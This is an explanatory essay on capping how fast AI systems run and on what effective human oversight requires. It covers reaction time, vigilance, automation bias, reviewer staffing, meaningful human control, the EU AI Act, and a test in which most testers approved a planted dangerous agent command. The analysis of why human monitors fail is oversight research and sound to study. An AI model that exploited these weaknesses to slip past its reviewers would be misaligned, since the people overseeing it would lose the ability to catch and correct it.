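# Speed limits on the most capable parts of AI systems, and human oversight of faster ones

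## Background: the parts of an AI system, how fast they run, and the kinds of human oversight

A run-speed cap limits how fast an AI system, or one part of it, may work once its developers have finished building it. Its usual purpose is to keep human oversight effective, since a person needs time to notice a mistake and stop it, and a fast enough system leaves no time for this. A selective cap applies only to the most capable part of a system, which can plan and reason about almost any subject, while the parts that each do one small job run faster. Unlike a pause in AI development, which companies, governments and researchers debated widely in 2026, a run-speed cap lets developers keep building new models and restricts only how fast anyone may run them. A pause would stop or delay the making of new models without limiting the speed of existing ones.

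The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, calls for hard caps on both the computation used to train AI and the computation used to run it, so that AI becomes neither too powerful nor too fast.

### An example system and its parts

A customer-service agent at an invented online shop can serve as an example. It reflects a real use, since OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, lists customer support and online shopping among the jobs for its fastest service in its announcement *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026).

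A customer writes to a shop that her kettle arrived cracked and that she was charged twice. A large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) reads the message and produces a plan. It can't read the shop's records directly, so it sends a short structured request to an account-lookup program, which returns the order and two charges of £40. The model then passes the case to a fraud filter, which returns a score between 0 and 1. The score is low and the shop's policy covers broken goods, so the model sends a request for an £80 refund to a payment program and writes the customer a reply.

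The language model is the general component of this system, the part that can plan and reason across most subjects. With different instructions, it could draft a contract or debug the shop's website. The lookup program, the fraud filter and the payment program are narrow components. Each does one bounded task and cannot set itself new goals. Aguirre defines narrow AI similarly, as AI that its makers train for one task or a small set of tasks and must retrain for anything else. "Narrow component" also includes ordinary software that involves no training, like the payment program.

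A component's kind depends on what it can do rather than on its current job. A language model whose only instruction is to sort incoming emails into five folders is still a general component, because a cleverly worded email might get it to do something else. A fraud filter, by contrast, can only output a number, whatever its input.

A narrow part can still do harm. The language model in the example only writes text. The payment program moves the money, so every effect the system has on the shop's bank account passes through it. A limit can therefore be placed on the part that plans or on the parts that act, and the two limits have different effects.

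### Four things that "speed" can mean

Suppose the shop receives 3,000 requests an hour and runs 20 copies of the language model. For each request, one copy writes about 800 tokens of reasoning and reply. (A token is the unit of text a language model reads and writes, on average somewhat shorter than an English word.) A copy writes 80 tokens per second, so the writing takes ten seconds, and waiting for the narrow programs adds two seconds. Each request ends in one refund.

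Four different numbers now describe how fast this system is:

- **Serial speed** is how many reasoning steps one copy completes per second. Tokens per second is the usual stand-in, so here it is 80.
- **The number of copies** is 20.
- **Throughput** is the total work per second of all copies together: 3,000 requests × 800 tokens ÷ 3,600 seconds, or about 667 tokens per second.
- **Actions per hour** counts what the system does to the world, here 3,000 refunds.

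Two equations connect them:

throughput = copies × serial speed × share of time that a copy spends writing

actions per hour = 3,600 × throughput ÷ tokens written per action

The copies in the example spend about 42% of their time writing and write 800 tokens per refund. Both ratios can vary, so any one of the four numbers can change while the other three stay the same.

| Change | Serial speed (tokens/s) | Copies | Throughput (tokens/s) | Refunds per hour | Time per request |
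|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80 | 20 | 667 | 3,000 | 12 s |
| Chips ten times as fast | 800 | 20 | 667 | 3,000 | 3 s |
| Twice as many copies | 80 | 40 | 667 | 3,000 | 12 s |
| Longer reasoning (1,200 tokens per request) | 80 | 20 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 17 s |
| One extra bulk refund to 10,000 customers | 80 | 20 | 667 | 13,000 | 12 s |

Faster chips don't change the hourly totals, because customers arrive no faster than before and the copies sit idle for longer. But a supervisor following a case as it unfolds has three seconds instead of twelve. Doubling the number of copies changes nothing on an average day, when about ten are busy at any moment. In a rush, though, the system can handle 40 cases at once instead of 20.

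Bulk refunds are a problem for a speed cap that covers only the general component. If the manufacturer recalls the kettle, the language model writes one request of ordinary length, "refund everyone who bought this item", and the payment program works through a list of 10,000 names. Refunds more than quadruple in that hour, but no measurement of the language model would show the increase.

Tenfold faster writing cut the time per request only fourfold, because the two seconds spent waiting for other programs remained. Real systems show the same pattern. OpenAI says its Ultrafast mode runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 14 times the speed of its standard service. Cerebras (2026), which supplies the hardware for Ultrafast, timed the model on a sample of professional tasks, including legal, financial and engineering documents, and found that it finished them 5.6 times as fast. On hard exam questions, which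 require little besides reasoning, it was 6.9 times as fast. If the 14-fold figure held throughout, writing tokens took up roughly 88% of the original time on the professional tasks and everything else took 12%. This split is only rough, because Cerebras was testing its own hardware and the 14-fold figure is a maximum.

### How fast models write and how fast people read

Adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute, according to a 2019 review by Marc Brysbaert that pooled 190 studies. The average for reading aloud was 183, and ordinary conversation is slower, at perhaps 150. By a common rule of thumb, a token is three-quarters of an English word, although the ratio varies with the model and the kind of text. At that ratio, a person reads about 5.3 tokens per second and speaks three or four.

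Leading models write roughly fifteen times as fast as people read. At the end of October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, which the benchmarking firm updates with its own measurements, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon highest for general capability and listed its output speed as 83 tokens per second. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 ran at 97 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 79, each in its most thorough setting.

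At 80 tokens per second, one copy writing without a break produces 288,000 tokens, or 216,000 words, in an hour. A person reading at 238 words per minute would need a little over 15 hours, or about two working days, just to read them, without checking anything.

Developers also sell speeds faster than these standard ones. Anthropic's *Fast mode* documentation describes a higher-priced option with up to 2.5 times the output speed, from the same model with unchanged capabilities. For Claude Opus 5.5, that would mean up to about 240 tokens per second, at a listed price of $40 per million output tokens. In an hour of continuous writing at that speed, one copy would produce about $35 worth of text, which would take a person 45 hours to read. At any plausible wage, paying someone to read it all would cost many times more than generating it.

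Specialised chips allow higher speeds. Ultrafast mode, which OpenAI was offering to a limited group of customers in August 2026, reaches up to 750 tokens per second. Amazon's Ergo, a model for programming and office work, writes more than 400 tokens per second on the company's general-purpose AI chip, according to The Korea Times' *Amazon unveils new open-weight AI model, faster chip at annual conference* (2026). With a second chip designed only for writing tokens, Amazon claims up to 2,200 tokens per second, according to Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* (2026), but this is also a limited preview.

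High speed used to mean a weak model, and to some extent it still does. The fastest model on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, Celeris-1, writes 1,663 tokens per second, but the firm's *Celeris-1* page classes it as a non-reasoning model, one that answers without working through the problem first. The second fastest, K2 Horizon, writes 681 tokens per second and scores 18 on the firm's intelligence index, compared with 59 for Gemini 4 Carbon. Ultrafast mode breaks this pattern. Cerebras states that it runs GPT-5.6 Sol with the same weights, numerical precision and reasoning settings as the standard service, and that only the hardware differs.

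Independent measurements of another model support the point that serial speed depends on both the model and its hardware. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis measured Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that anyone can download, at 981 tokens per second on Cerebras chips. That was 23 times the median speed across providers of the same model, which implies a median of about 43 tokens per second. A regulator who knew which model a company was running would therefore still know little about how fast it ran.

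| | Tokens per second | Hours for a person to read one hour of output | Who measured or claimed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person reading silently | 5.3 | 1 | Brysbaert |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 79 | 15 | Artificial Analysis |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 83 | 16 | Artificial Analysis |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 97 | 18 | Artificial Analysis |
| Claude Opus 5.5, fast mode | up to about 240 | 45 | Calculated from Anthropic's multiple |
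| Ergo, standard chip | over 400 | 76 | Amazon, via The Korea Times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | up to 750 | 142 | OpenAI |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras chips | 981 | 185 | Artificial Analysis, via VentureBeat |
| Celeris-1 | 1,663 | 314 | Artificial Analysis |
| Ergo, with the added chip | up to 2,200 | 416 | Amazon, via Hardwareluxx |

Output speed is also a poor guide to how long a person waits for an answer, because models differ greatly in how much they write before answering. Artificial Analysis lists a delay of 644 seconds before the first token from Claude Opus 5.5 in its most thorough setting and 13 seconds in its medium setting, at fairly similar serial speeds (97 and 79 tokens per second). If the model writes its preliminary reasoning at the same pace as its answer, it has time to write about 62,000 tokens during the longer delay. A person would need more than three hours to read that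 much reasoning.

The same arithmetic applies to a telephone version of the shop's agent. Its voice has to speak at human speed, so a faster chip only lets the model write more reasoning during pauses, and the caller would notice no difference in pace. In a two-second pause, a model running at 80 tokens per second can write 160 tokens of reasoning. At 750 tokens per second, it can write 1,500, which would take a person nearly five minutes to read.

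All of these comparisons somewhat understate how well people can keep up, because people rarely need to read everything. Most of the text in the kettle case is routine, and a supervisor may care only about the line with the amount on it. But the comparisons also make oversight look easier than it is, because finding the error in a chain of reasoning is much harder than reading it, and nobody reads attentively for 15 hours, whatever their reading speed.

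### Why one copy has a ceiling

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it, so a single copy cannot work on the end of an answer while it is still writing the beginning. It can process many tokens of a long prompt at once, though. For each new token, the chip has to read the model's weights, the billions of numbers set by training. On the graphics processors (GPUs) that run most AI, the weights are stored in separate memory chips and must be moved to the processor each time. Cerebras gives this as the main reason large models respond slowly, and Computertrends' *Amazon představil Trainium3SR* reports the same reasoning behind Amazon's new chip, that moving the data takes longer than the calculations.

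This gives a simple upper bound:

serial speed ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

Ergo makes a convenient illustration. It has 1.1 trillion weights, but uses only 55 billion of them for any one token, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Opens Amazon Ergo Weights, Reports Up to 2,200 Tokens per Second* (2026). At one byte per weight, the chip must fetch 55 gigabytes for each token. A recent AMD processor, the MI455X, can read at most 23.3 terabytes per second from its memory, a figure from PCQuest's *AMD challenges Nvidia with new Instinct MI400 GPUs*. Dividing the one by the other gives about 420 tokens per second for a single such processor, before counting any other delay. (Ergo would not in fact fit on one. It needs about 1,100 gigabytes at that precision and the MI455X has 432.)

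Spreading the model across several processors combines their bandwidth, which makes it faster at first. But the processors then have to exchange results after every layer of the model, and Cerebras describes a crossover point beyond which more hardware makes the model slower. Cerebras has a commercial interest in saying so, as it sells the alternative, a wafer-sized chip with memory directly beside the processing cores. It puts the chip's combined bandwidth at 21 petabytes per second, about 900 times that of the AMD part. Amazon, a competitor, has made a similar choice with its new chip, which has no separate memory. The limit on serial speed therefore depends on engineering and can rise abruptly when the design changes, but a company cannot get past it simply by buying more of the same hardware.

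Running extra copies avoids this obstacle, because two customers' conversations do not depend on each other, and a chip that has fetched a weight can use it for hundreds of conversations before fetching the next. PCQuest reports AMD's claim that one MI455X running the model DeepSeek-R1 produces 21,333 tokens per second, about as much as 270 copies at 80 tokens per second. The figure comes from a company test in which all the requests are available at the start and only total output counts, so it does not show how fast any single response was produced.

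The supply of chips, and of the money and electricity for them, limits the number of copies, and chip supply has been growing quickly. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold between the second quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2026 (90% range 4.2 to 5.1), according to the Russian-language report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). Peak arithmetic capacity grew only 2.6-fold over the same year. The two figures differ because Epoch's method, set out in Li (2026), *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, counts memory and communication between chips as well as raw arithmetic. This difference matters for any cap that a regulator might write in FLOP/s (arithmetic operations per second). The estimate describes what the hardware could do in principle. When Epoch checked one recent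 Nvidia chip on a real model, it got about half the calculated throughput. Epoch also expects growth to slow as the improvement between chip generations gets smaller.

### In the loop, on the loop and out of the loop

Human oversight has a fairly settled core meaning. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) defines it as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when necessary, whether by correcting one output, halting a process or retraining the whole system. To intervene, they need to understand when to act and have enough control for the action to work.

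Three common terms describe a person's role when the system acts. With a **human in the loop**, a person must approve an action before it happens. At the shop, a clerk would see each proposed refund and click "approve" or "reject". With a **human on the loop**, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Refunds would go out automatically while a supervisor watched on a screen and could press a button to freeze the payment program. With a **human out of the loop**, refunds would go out and nobody could stop them as they happened.

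A single system usually mixes these kinds of oversight. The shop might let the language model look up accounts with nobody watching, pay refunds under £100 with a supervisor on the loop, and hold anything larger for a clerk to approve. The choice has a large effect on staffing costs. If a clerk needs 20 seconds per refund, approving all 3,000 an hour takes 17 clerks working without a break. Reading everything the 20 copies write would take about 126 people. Putting a supervisor on the loop is attractive because one person can watch the screen.

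Whether she is really on the loop depends on timing, not on the organisation chart. If she needs a minute to spot a wrong refund, and the payment becomes final twelve seconds after the customer's message arrives, she is out of the loop for that refund, though she can still prevent the next one. Speeding up the language model can therefore move a person from one category of oversight to another without anybody deciding that it should.

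People can also oversee a system without watching it live. Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight, in which someone can change or stop a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, in which people review results in bulk over days or weeks and then redesign or retrain the system. They add a compliance layer for enforcing laws and contracts. An analyst at the shop who reviews last week's refunds and finds that the fraud filter has been missing a certain kind of claim is doing systemic oversight. The model's writing speed makes little difference to her work, whether it is 80 or 800 tokens per second. Her review can help prevent future losses, but it comes too late to stop a mistaken bulk refund. If the payment program processes 1,000 customers a second, someone would have ten seconds to stop a refund to 10,000 customers.

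## What a person needs in order to control a fast system

A supervisor who has ten seconds to stop a mistaken bulk refund will succeed only if she can respond in less than ten seconds. The same condition holds for any system that acts without waiting for a person's approval:

response time < decision window

The decision window runs from the first visible sign of a problem to the point at which nobody can prevent or undo the harm. Response time starts at the same sign and ends when the person's intervention takes effect. It has four parts:

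response time = time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act

Suppose a manufacturer recalls one batch of 400 kettles, and a shop's language model mistakenly requests refunds for all 10,000 customers who ever bought a kettle. An alert appears on the supervisor's screen as the payment program starts. She might take 5 seconds to see it, 40 to compare the customer list with the recall notice, 30 to decide whether to freeze every refund in the shop, and 5 to do it. She would need 80 seconds in total, but a program that pays 1,000 customers a second would finish in 10. At 50 customers a second, she would stop it with 6,000 refunds still unpaid. If the bank held each payment for five minutes before making it final, she could cancel all of them even if the program ran at full speed. Slowing the language model would help only if its plan showed the mistake and somebody read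 the plan before the payment program started.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, apply a similar inequality to a slower process, in which developers change a system faster than they can assess the changes and update its safeguards. They add that missing the deadline doesn't prove that control has failed, because existing restrictions may already cover the change. The same is true of single actions, since the supervisor's speed matters much less if the payment program refuses any job above 500 refunds.

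### Noticing

People are bad at watching for rare events. Norman Mackworth (1948) built a laboratory version of a wartime radar watch, in which volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank clock face, one step each second. They pressed a key whenever it made a double step, which happened 12 times every half-hour. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that.

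The speed of events affects this decline. Raja Parasuraman (1979) found that people's ability to tell a signal from a non-signal fell during a session only when events came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. A supervisor checking a stream of refunds against the shop's policy is doing this kind of task, and a faster system would make her attention more likely to fail.

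People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to search cluttered pictures for a target. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. If an agent makes one serious mistake in a thousand actions, its mistakes are ten times rarer still. So improving the agent reduces the number of errors but makes a reviewer more likely to miss each one that remains.

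Good design can reduce these problems considerably. Mackworth's volunteers kept up their early performance when he told them after each signal whether they had caught it, and also when they alternated half-hour watches with half-hour rests. In later work (2007), Wolfe's group cut misses by inserting short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, between long stretches of rare ones. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly recommends planting synthetic failures among the AI agents' actions awaiting approval and measuring how many the reviewers catch. The paper proposes this as a test of reviewers, but the laboratory results suggest that planted errors, with feedback, could also keep them alert.

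An automatic alarm can replace a person watching the system and cut the time it takes to notice a problem to a second or two. But it works only for problems that somebody anticipated, and a general component can fail in unforeseen ways.

### Understanding

Researchers have measured short-notice takeovers most thoroughly in partly automated driving, where the car drives itself and alerts the driver to resume control when it reaches its limits. Bo Zhang and colleagues (2019) pooled 129 studies and found average takeover times from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds, with an overall mean of about 2.7 seconds. Many of these experiments staged an emergency, but in a simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017), 26 drivers with no reason to hurry took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control.

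Studies usually measure takeover time up to the moment the driver steers or brakes, which can come well before she understands the situation. Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014) kept measuring after drivers took the wheel in a simulator, and found that the drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. This longer recovery time is probably the better guide for overseers of AI, because a quick but confused intervention in a complicated system can itself do harm.

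Zhang's group found that drivers responded faster to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual takeover request, and faster if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. Holding a phone or tablet slowed them down. Alerts and practice therefore shorten the first reaction, but there is less reason to think they ensure understanding. Trent Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track for 30 minutes, then put a stationary car or a large bag in its path. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the drivers had been told explicitly about the system's limits, but 21 of the 76 still crashed while looking straight at the obstacle. They saw it in time but apparently expected the car to deal with it.

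These drivers at least knew what kind of information they were reading. Naito (2026) points out in *Flow-by-Flow* that someone reading a thermometer knows in advance that the number is a temperature, but a reader of a generative model's output must first work out whether a passage is a fact, an inference, an opinion or a calculation, because each needs a different check. This work comes from the model's generality, so better accuracy doesn't remove it. At the shop, a fraud score of 0.9 takes a moment to interpret, while a paragraph from the language model explaining why a customer deserves an exception might take minutes.

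Automation also erodes the knowledge a person needs to understand a failure. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which drew on industrial process control. Designers automate a job because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator to handle whatever they couldn't automate. The operator gets less practice and faces the hardest cases. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, where people rarely need to step in, may require the most spending on training.

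### Deciding

A person who has understood a situation may still defer to the machine. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) had students do simulated flight tasks. Some students had an automated aid that was usually right, and all of them had gauges that were always correct. Students with the aid caught 59% of the events it failed to flag, compared with 97% for students without it. When the aid recommended a wrong action that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about two-thirds of the time.

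Experience protects people only partly from this automation bias. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

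Reviews of many studies show smaller effects in the same direction. Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt (2012) reviewed 74 studies of automation bias, mostly in medicine, and estimated that wrong advice from decision software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) reviewed 106 experiments on a broader question and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. They still usually did better than people working without AI, so the finding doesn't support removing the AI, but it is evidence against assuming that a human check adds accuracy.

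Time pressure makes reviewers more lenient. Naito cites evidence from patent offices, where examiners get fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. These examiners are trained professionals who still have hours for each case, far more time than most overseers of AI agents could expect.

Training has had limited success against automation bias. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010) reviewed the evidence and concluded that the bias affects both novices and experts, and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. Exposure to real failures works somewhat better than warnings. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Manzey (2008) found that people who had seen a diagnostic aid make mistakes during training checked it more carefully afterwards, though still incompletely. Naito notes that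 explanations of the machine's reasoning have often failed to reduce the bias.

Making people think before they see an AI's answer works better than just explaining the answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) compared ordinary explanations with designs that made people commit to their own answer first, wait for the AI's suggestion or ask for it. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions but didn't eliminate it, and people disliked the designs that helped most. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, list similar measures, such as requiring reviewers to write down a reason for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. Nearly all of these remedies take time, so an organisation can use them only where people have long enough to decide.

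Bainbridge identified a more basic limit. If a computer makes a decision because it can do so faster and with more information than a person, the person can't check in real time that it is following its rules, and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Training or a better display wouldn't change this, but slowing the computer down might.

### Acting

Pressing a button takes about a second, but an intervention takes much longer if the overseer has to find someone with the right password, get a manager's permission or work out which of several programs to stop. At the shop, stopping the language model wouldn't stop a bulk refund that the payment program had already begun. A safe state may also be hard to reach, because a system that stops halfway through moving records between databases can leave errors in both.

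Organisations can shorten this part of response time more easily than the other three. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends giving reviewers the authority to stop an agent, pause a workflow, revoke the agent's access to tools and roll back actions it has prepared. The ability to roll back actions also lengthens the decision window, because people can still respond while the harm is reversible. Darapaneni and colleagues propose that every tool with a reversible effect should come with a ready-made action to reverse it, but they warn that undoing a database entry doesn't always undo its effect in the world. For example, the recipient of a recalled email may already have read it.

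### Requirements beyond time

An overseer needs more than time to have control. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a reviewer also needs usable evidence, the authority to intervene and a means of changing the outcome, and that approval becomes largely a formality without them. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) uses a list from earlier work by Sarah Sterz and colleagues, according to which effective overseers have the power to change what happens, know enough to recognise a risk, are in command of themselves (rather than exhausted, for example) and want to do the job properly.

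Fast systems strain a person's motivation to oversee them. Faas and colleagues ran workshops with four groups of three people, who had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers, or under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check everything, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the system was strong or weak, or to concentrate on borderline grades. The groups were small and the study measured experiences rather than accuracy, so it can't show whether these strategies caught more errors.

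The skills a person needs depend on the kind of oversight. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding aims: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and performing better together with the AI than either would alone. To take over, a person must be able to do the job by hand. Detecting errors requires knowing how the system goes wrong, which is possible without being able to do the job as well as the system does.

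People may have formal authority that they cannot use in practice. A clerk, for example, may be allowed to reject refunds but have to meet a target of 180 approvals an hour. Darapaneni and colleagues therefore recommend that overriding the machine should not harm the careers of people who work under throughput targets, and that managers review the cases where people agreed with the machine as well as those where they disagreed. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of human control when people have responsibility without these powers. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position, who is blamed for a failure they could not have prevented.

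### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) traces it to a 2013 report on British weapon systems by the campaign group Article 36. UN discussions took it up the following year. Its supporters wanted more than a human presence because, as *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* explains, an operator in the loop often has incomplete information, little time and a tendency to accept what the system proposes. Gathering complete information would take long enough to defeat the purpose of using the system.

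The phrase still has no universally accepted definition, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven gave it an influential philosophical basis in *Meaningful Human Control Over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two necessary conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
- **Tracing:** it is always possible to trace the outcome back to at least one person along the chain of design and operation.

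Tracking requires a system's behaviour to change as its controllers' reasons change, but it does not require a person to steer or even watch the system. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts tracking with engineering theories of control, which centre on the causal link between controller and machine. A clerk who approves every refund without reading it has a causal link to the refunds, but which ones are approved doesn't depend on her reasons.

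An airbag meets both conditions even though it inflates within a few hundredths of a second, with nobody overseeing it. It responds to the relevant fact, a crash, for the reason its designers had in mind, and engineers who understood the trigger approved it. Darapaneni and colleagues interpret the tracking condition more strictly. They hold that a system fails it if the system runs autonomously and allows intervention only in extreme situations. An airbag would fail by that standard, so their interpretation seems too strict for devices with one bounded function.

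For a general component, their worry is more convincing. Engineers can test an airbag against nearly every kind of crash they expect it to meet, but nobody can list the situations that a language model with access to a bank account will face. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven originally required a system to respond to human reasons "demonstrably and verifiably", a phrase quoted in *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*, a study of physicians' attitudes to decision software. If people can't verify this before the system runs, they have to do some of the verification while it runs, and its speed then matters again.

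Tracing also requires the person to have a proper moral understanding of what the system does, so a name on a form is not enough. Darapaneni and colleagues give the example of a loan company where someone reviews about 300 of an agent's proposals a day, some of which would freeze a customer's account. Over eight hours without a break, that is about 96 seconds per proposal. They argue that a reviewer who approves most proposals by reflex does not satisfy the tracing condition, and that the company remains accountable for the results.

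### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes several of these requirements legal duties for "high-risk" systems. These include systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk.

Under the current text, which the European Commission publishes as *Article 14: Human oversight*, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be in a position to:

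- understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state

The EU AI Act requires two competent people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. *Article 26* of the Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

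None of this applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and delayed key obligations, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* by the law firm White & Case. The high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

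Article 14 sets no maximum speed, minimum decision time or limit on how many systems one person may oversee. Rules for automated driving can be more specific. Under UN Regulation No. 157, a car with automated lane keeping that asks its driver to take over must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins an emergency stop procedure. The word "effectively" in Article 14 arguably implies a similar duty, since a person cannot effectively oversee a system whose errors become final before they can react. But courts have had no chance to settle this, and the article allows oversight measures to vary with the risk and the system's autonomy.

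The AI Act's duty on automation bias looks weak. It requires providers to enable awareness of the bias, but in experiments, instructions alone have not prevented it. In *Automation bias in the AI Act* (2025), the legal scholars Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce, and that the Act's focus on providers neglects how design and context cause the bias. A hospital or bank that gives its reviewers 15 seconds per case may contribute more to the bias than the company that built the software.

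### How many reviewers a system needs

The response-time condition concerns one action. A system that takes thousands of actions also needs enough people, and a simple formula gives the minimum:

reviewers = actions per hour × share reviewed × hours per review ÷ share of working time usable for review

Suppose a company runs 50 agents that each take 20 actions an hour. Reviewers check 10% of the actions, spend two minutes on each, and can spend 80% of their working time reviewing. The agents take 1,000 actions an hour, of which 100 are reviewed. Those reviews take 3.33 hours of work, so the company needs just over four reviewers.

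If the agents become ten times as fast and have enough work to fill the time, the company needs almost 42 reviewers. To manage with the original staff, it would have to cut either the share of the work it reviews or the time it spends on each review to a tenth.

| | Actions per hour | Share reviewed | Time per review | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 10% | 2 min | 4.2 |
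| Ten times as fast | 10,000 | 10% | 2 min | 41.7 |
| Same staff, fewer reviews | 10,000 | 1% | 2 min | 4.2 |
| Same staff, shorter reviews | 10,000 | 10% | 12 s | 4.2 |

A person can read about 48 words in 12 seconds. Reviewing a smaller share of a system's activity is the more plausible choice, and actual shares can be far below 1%. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) estimates that people review 0.0001% or less of AI agent activity at Anthropic.

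The formula leaves out waiting. According to *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of offices that use AI, each extra minute a reviewer spends on one item delays everything in the queue behind it. For actions that need approval or can still be reversed, this delay becomes part of the response time. Five reviewers with 80% usable time amount to four people reviewing at any moment. If cases arrive at random and reviews vary in length around two minutes, standard queueing theory gives these average waits before a review begins:

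| Actions per hour (10% reviewed) | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 minutes |
| 1,100 | 5 minutes |
| 1,150 | 11 minutes |
| 1,200 | grows without limit |

A 15% increase in the agents' speed therefore makes the wait more than five times as long. An oversight team that looks large enough on an average day can stop being useful during a modest rush, when something is also more likely to go wrong.

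Hiring helps less than it might seem if the load keeps growing. Naito compares the total review time that a set of outputs needs with the time that reviewers have, and considers a load that grows by a fixed percentage each year. For a fixed staff, a one-off increase in capacity delays overload by:

delay in years = ln(factor by which capacity rises) ÷ ln(1 + yearly growth of the load)

If the work grows 30% a year, doubling the staff is enough for 2.6 years. If the actions of AI agents grew as fast as Epoch AI's estimate of the capacity to run them, 4.6-fold in a year, doubling the staff would be enough for about five and a half months. Naito calls the underlying constraint an uncalibrated hypothesis. The second figure depends on companies using all of the new capacity, and on the share of actions reviewed and the time per review staying the same.

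A company that runs its own agents can control how much work they send to reviewers, unlike the patent offices and courts in Naito's argument, which can't easily control how much material outsiders send them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum sustainable review load for each reviewer and tracking the age of the queue, the time spent on each item and the share of planted errors caught. If the load exceeds the maximum, the system has to add delays, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers, so the number of reviewers determines how fast the agents may run. The same guidance lets automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions so that reviewers can spend their time on irreversible, unfamiliar or high-impact ones.

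## What happens when people supervise AI agents

Most of the classic experiments on attention and trust involved radar, cars or medical images. Since 2025, researchers and companies have also measured how people oversee agents built on language models. Nearly all of this evidence concerns agents that write software, where the tools record each approval and each change to the code. One Anthropic analysis covered about 400,000 sessions in which about 235,000 people used its coding agent, Claude Code.

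### Permission prompts

Claude Code can edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. In manual mode, it asks the user for approval first. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company had earlier reported 93% in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

If 97% of commands are harmless, an attentive user would approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To test attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a practice environment. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what was being measured. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the command.

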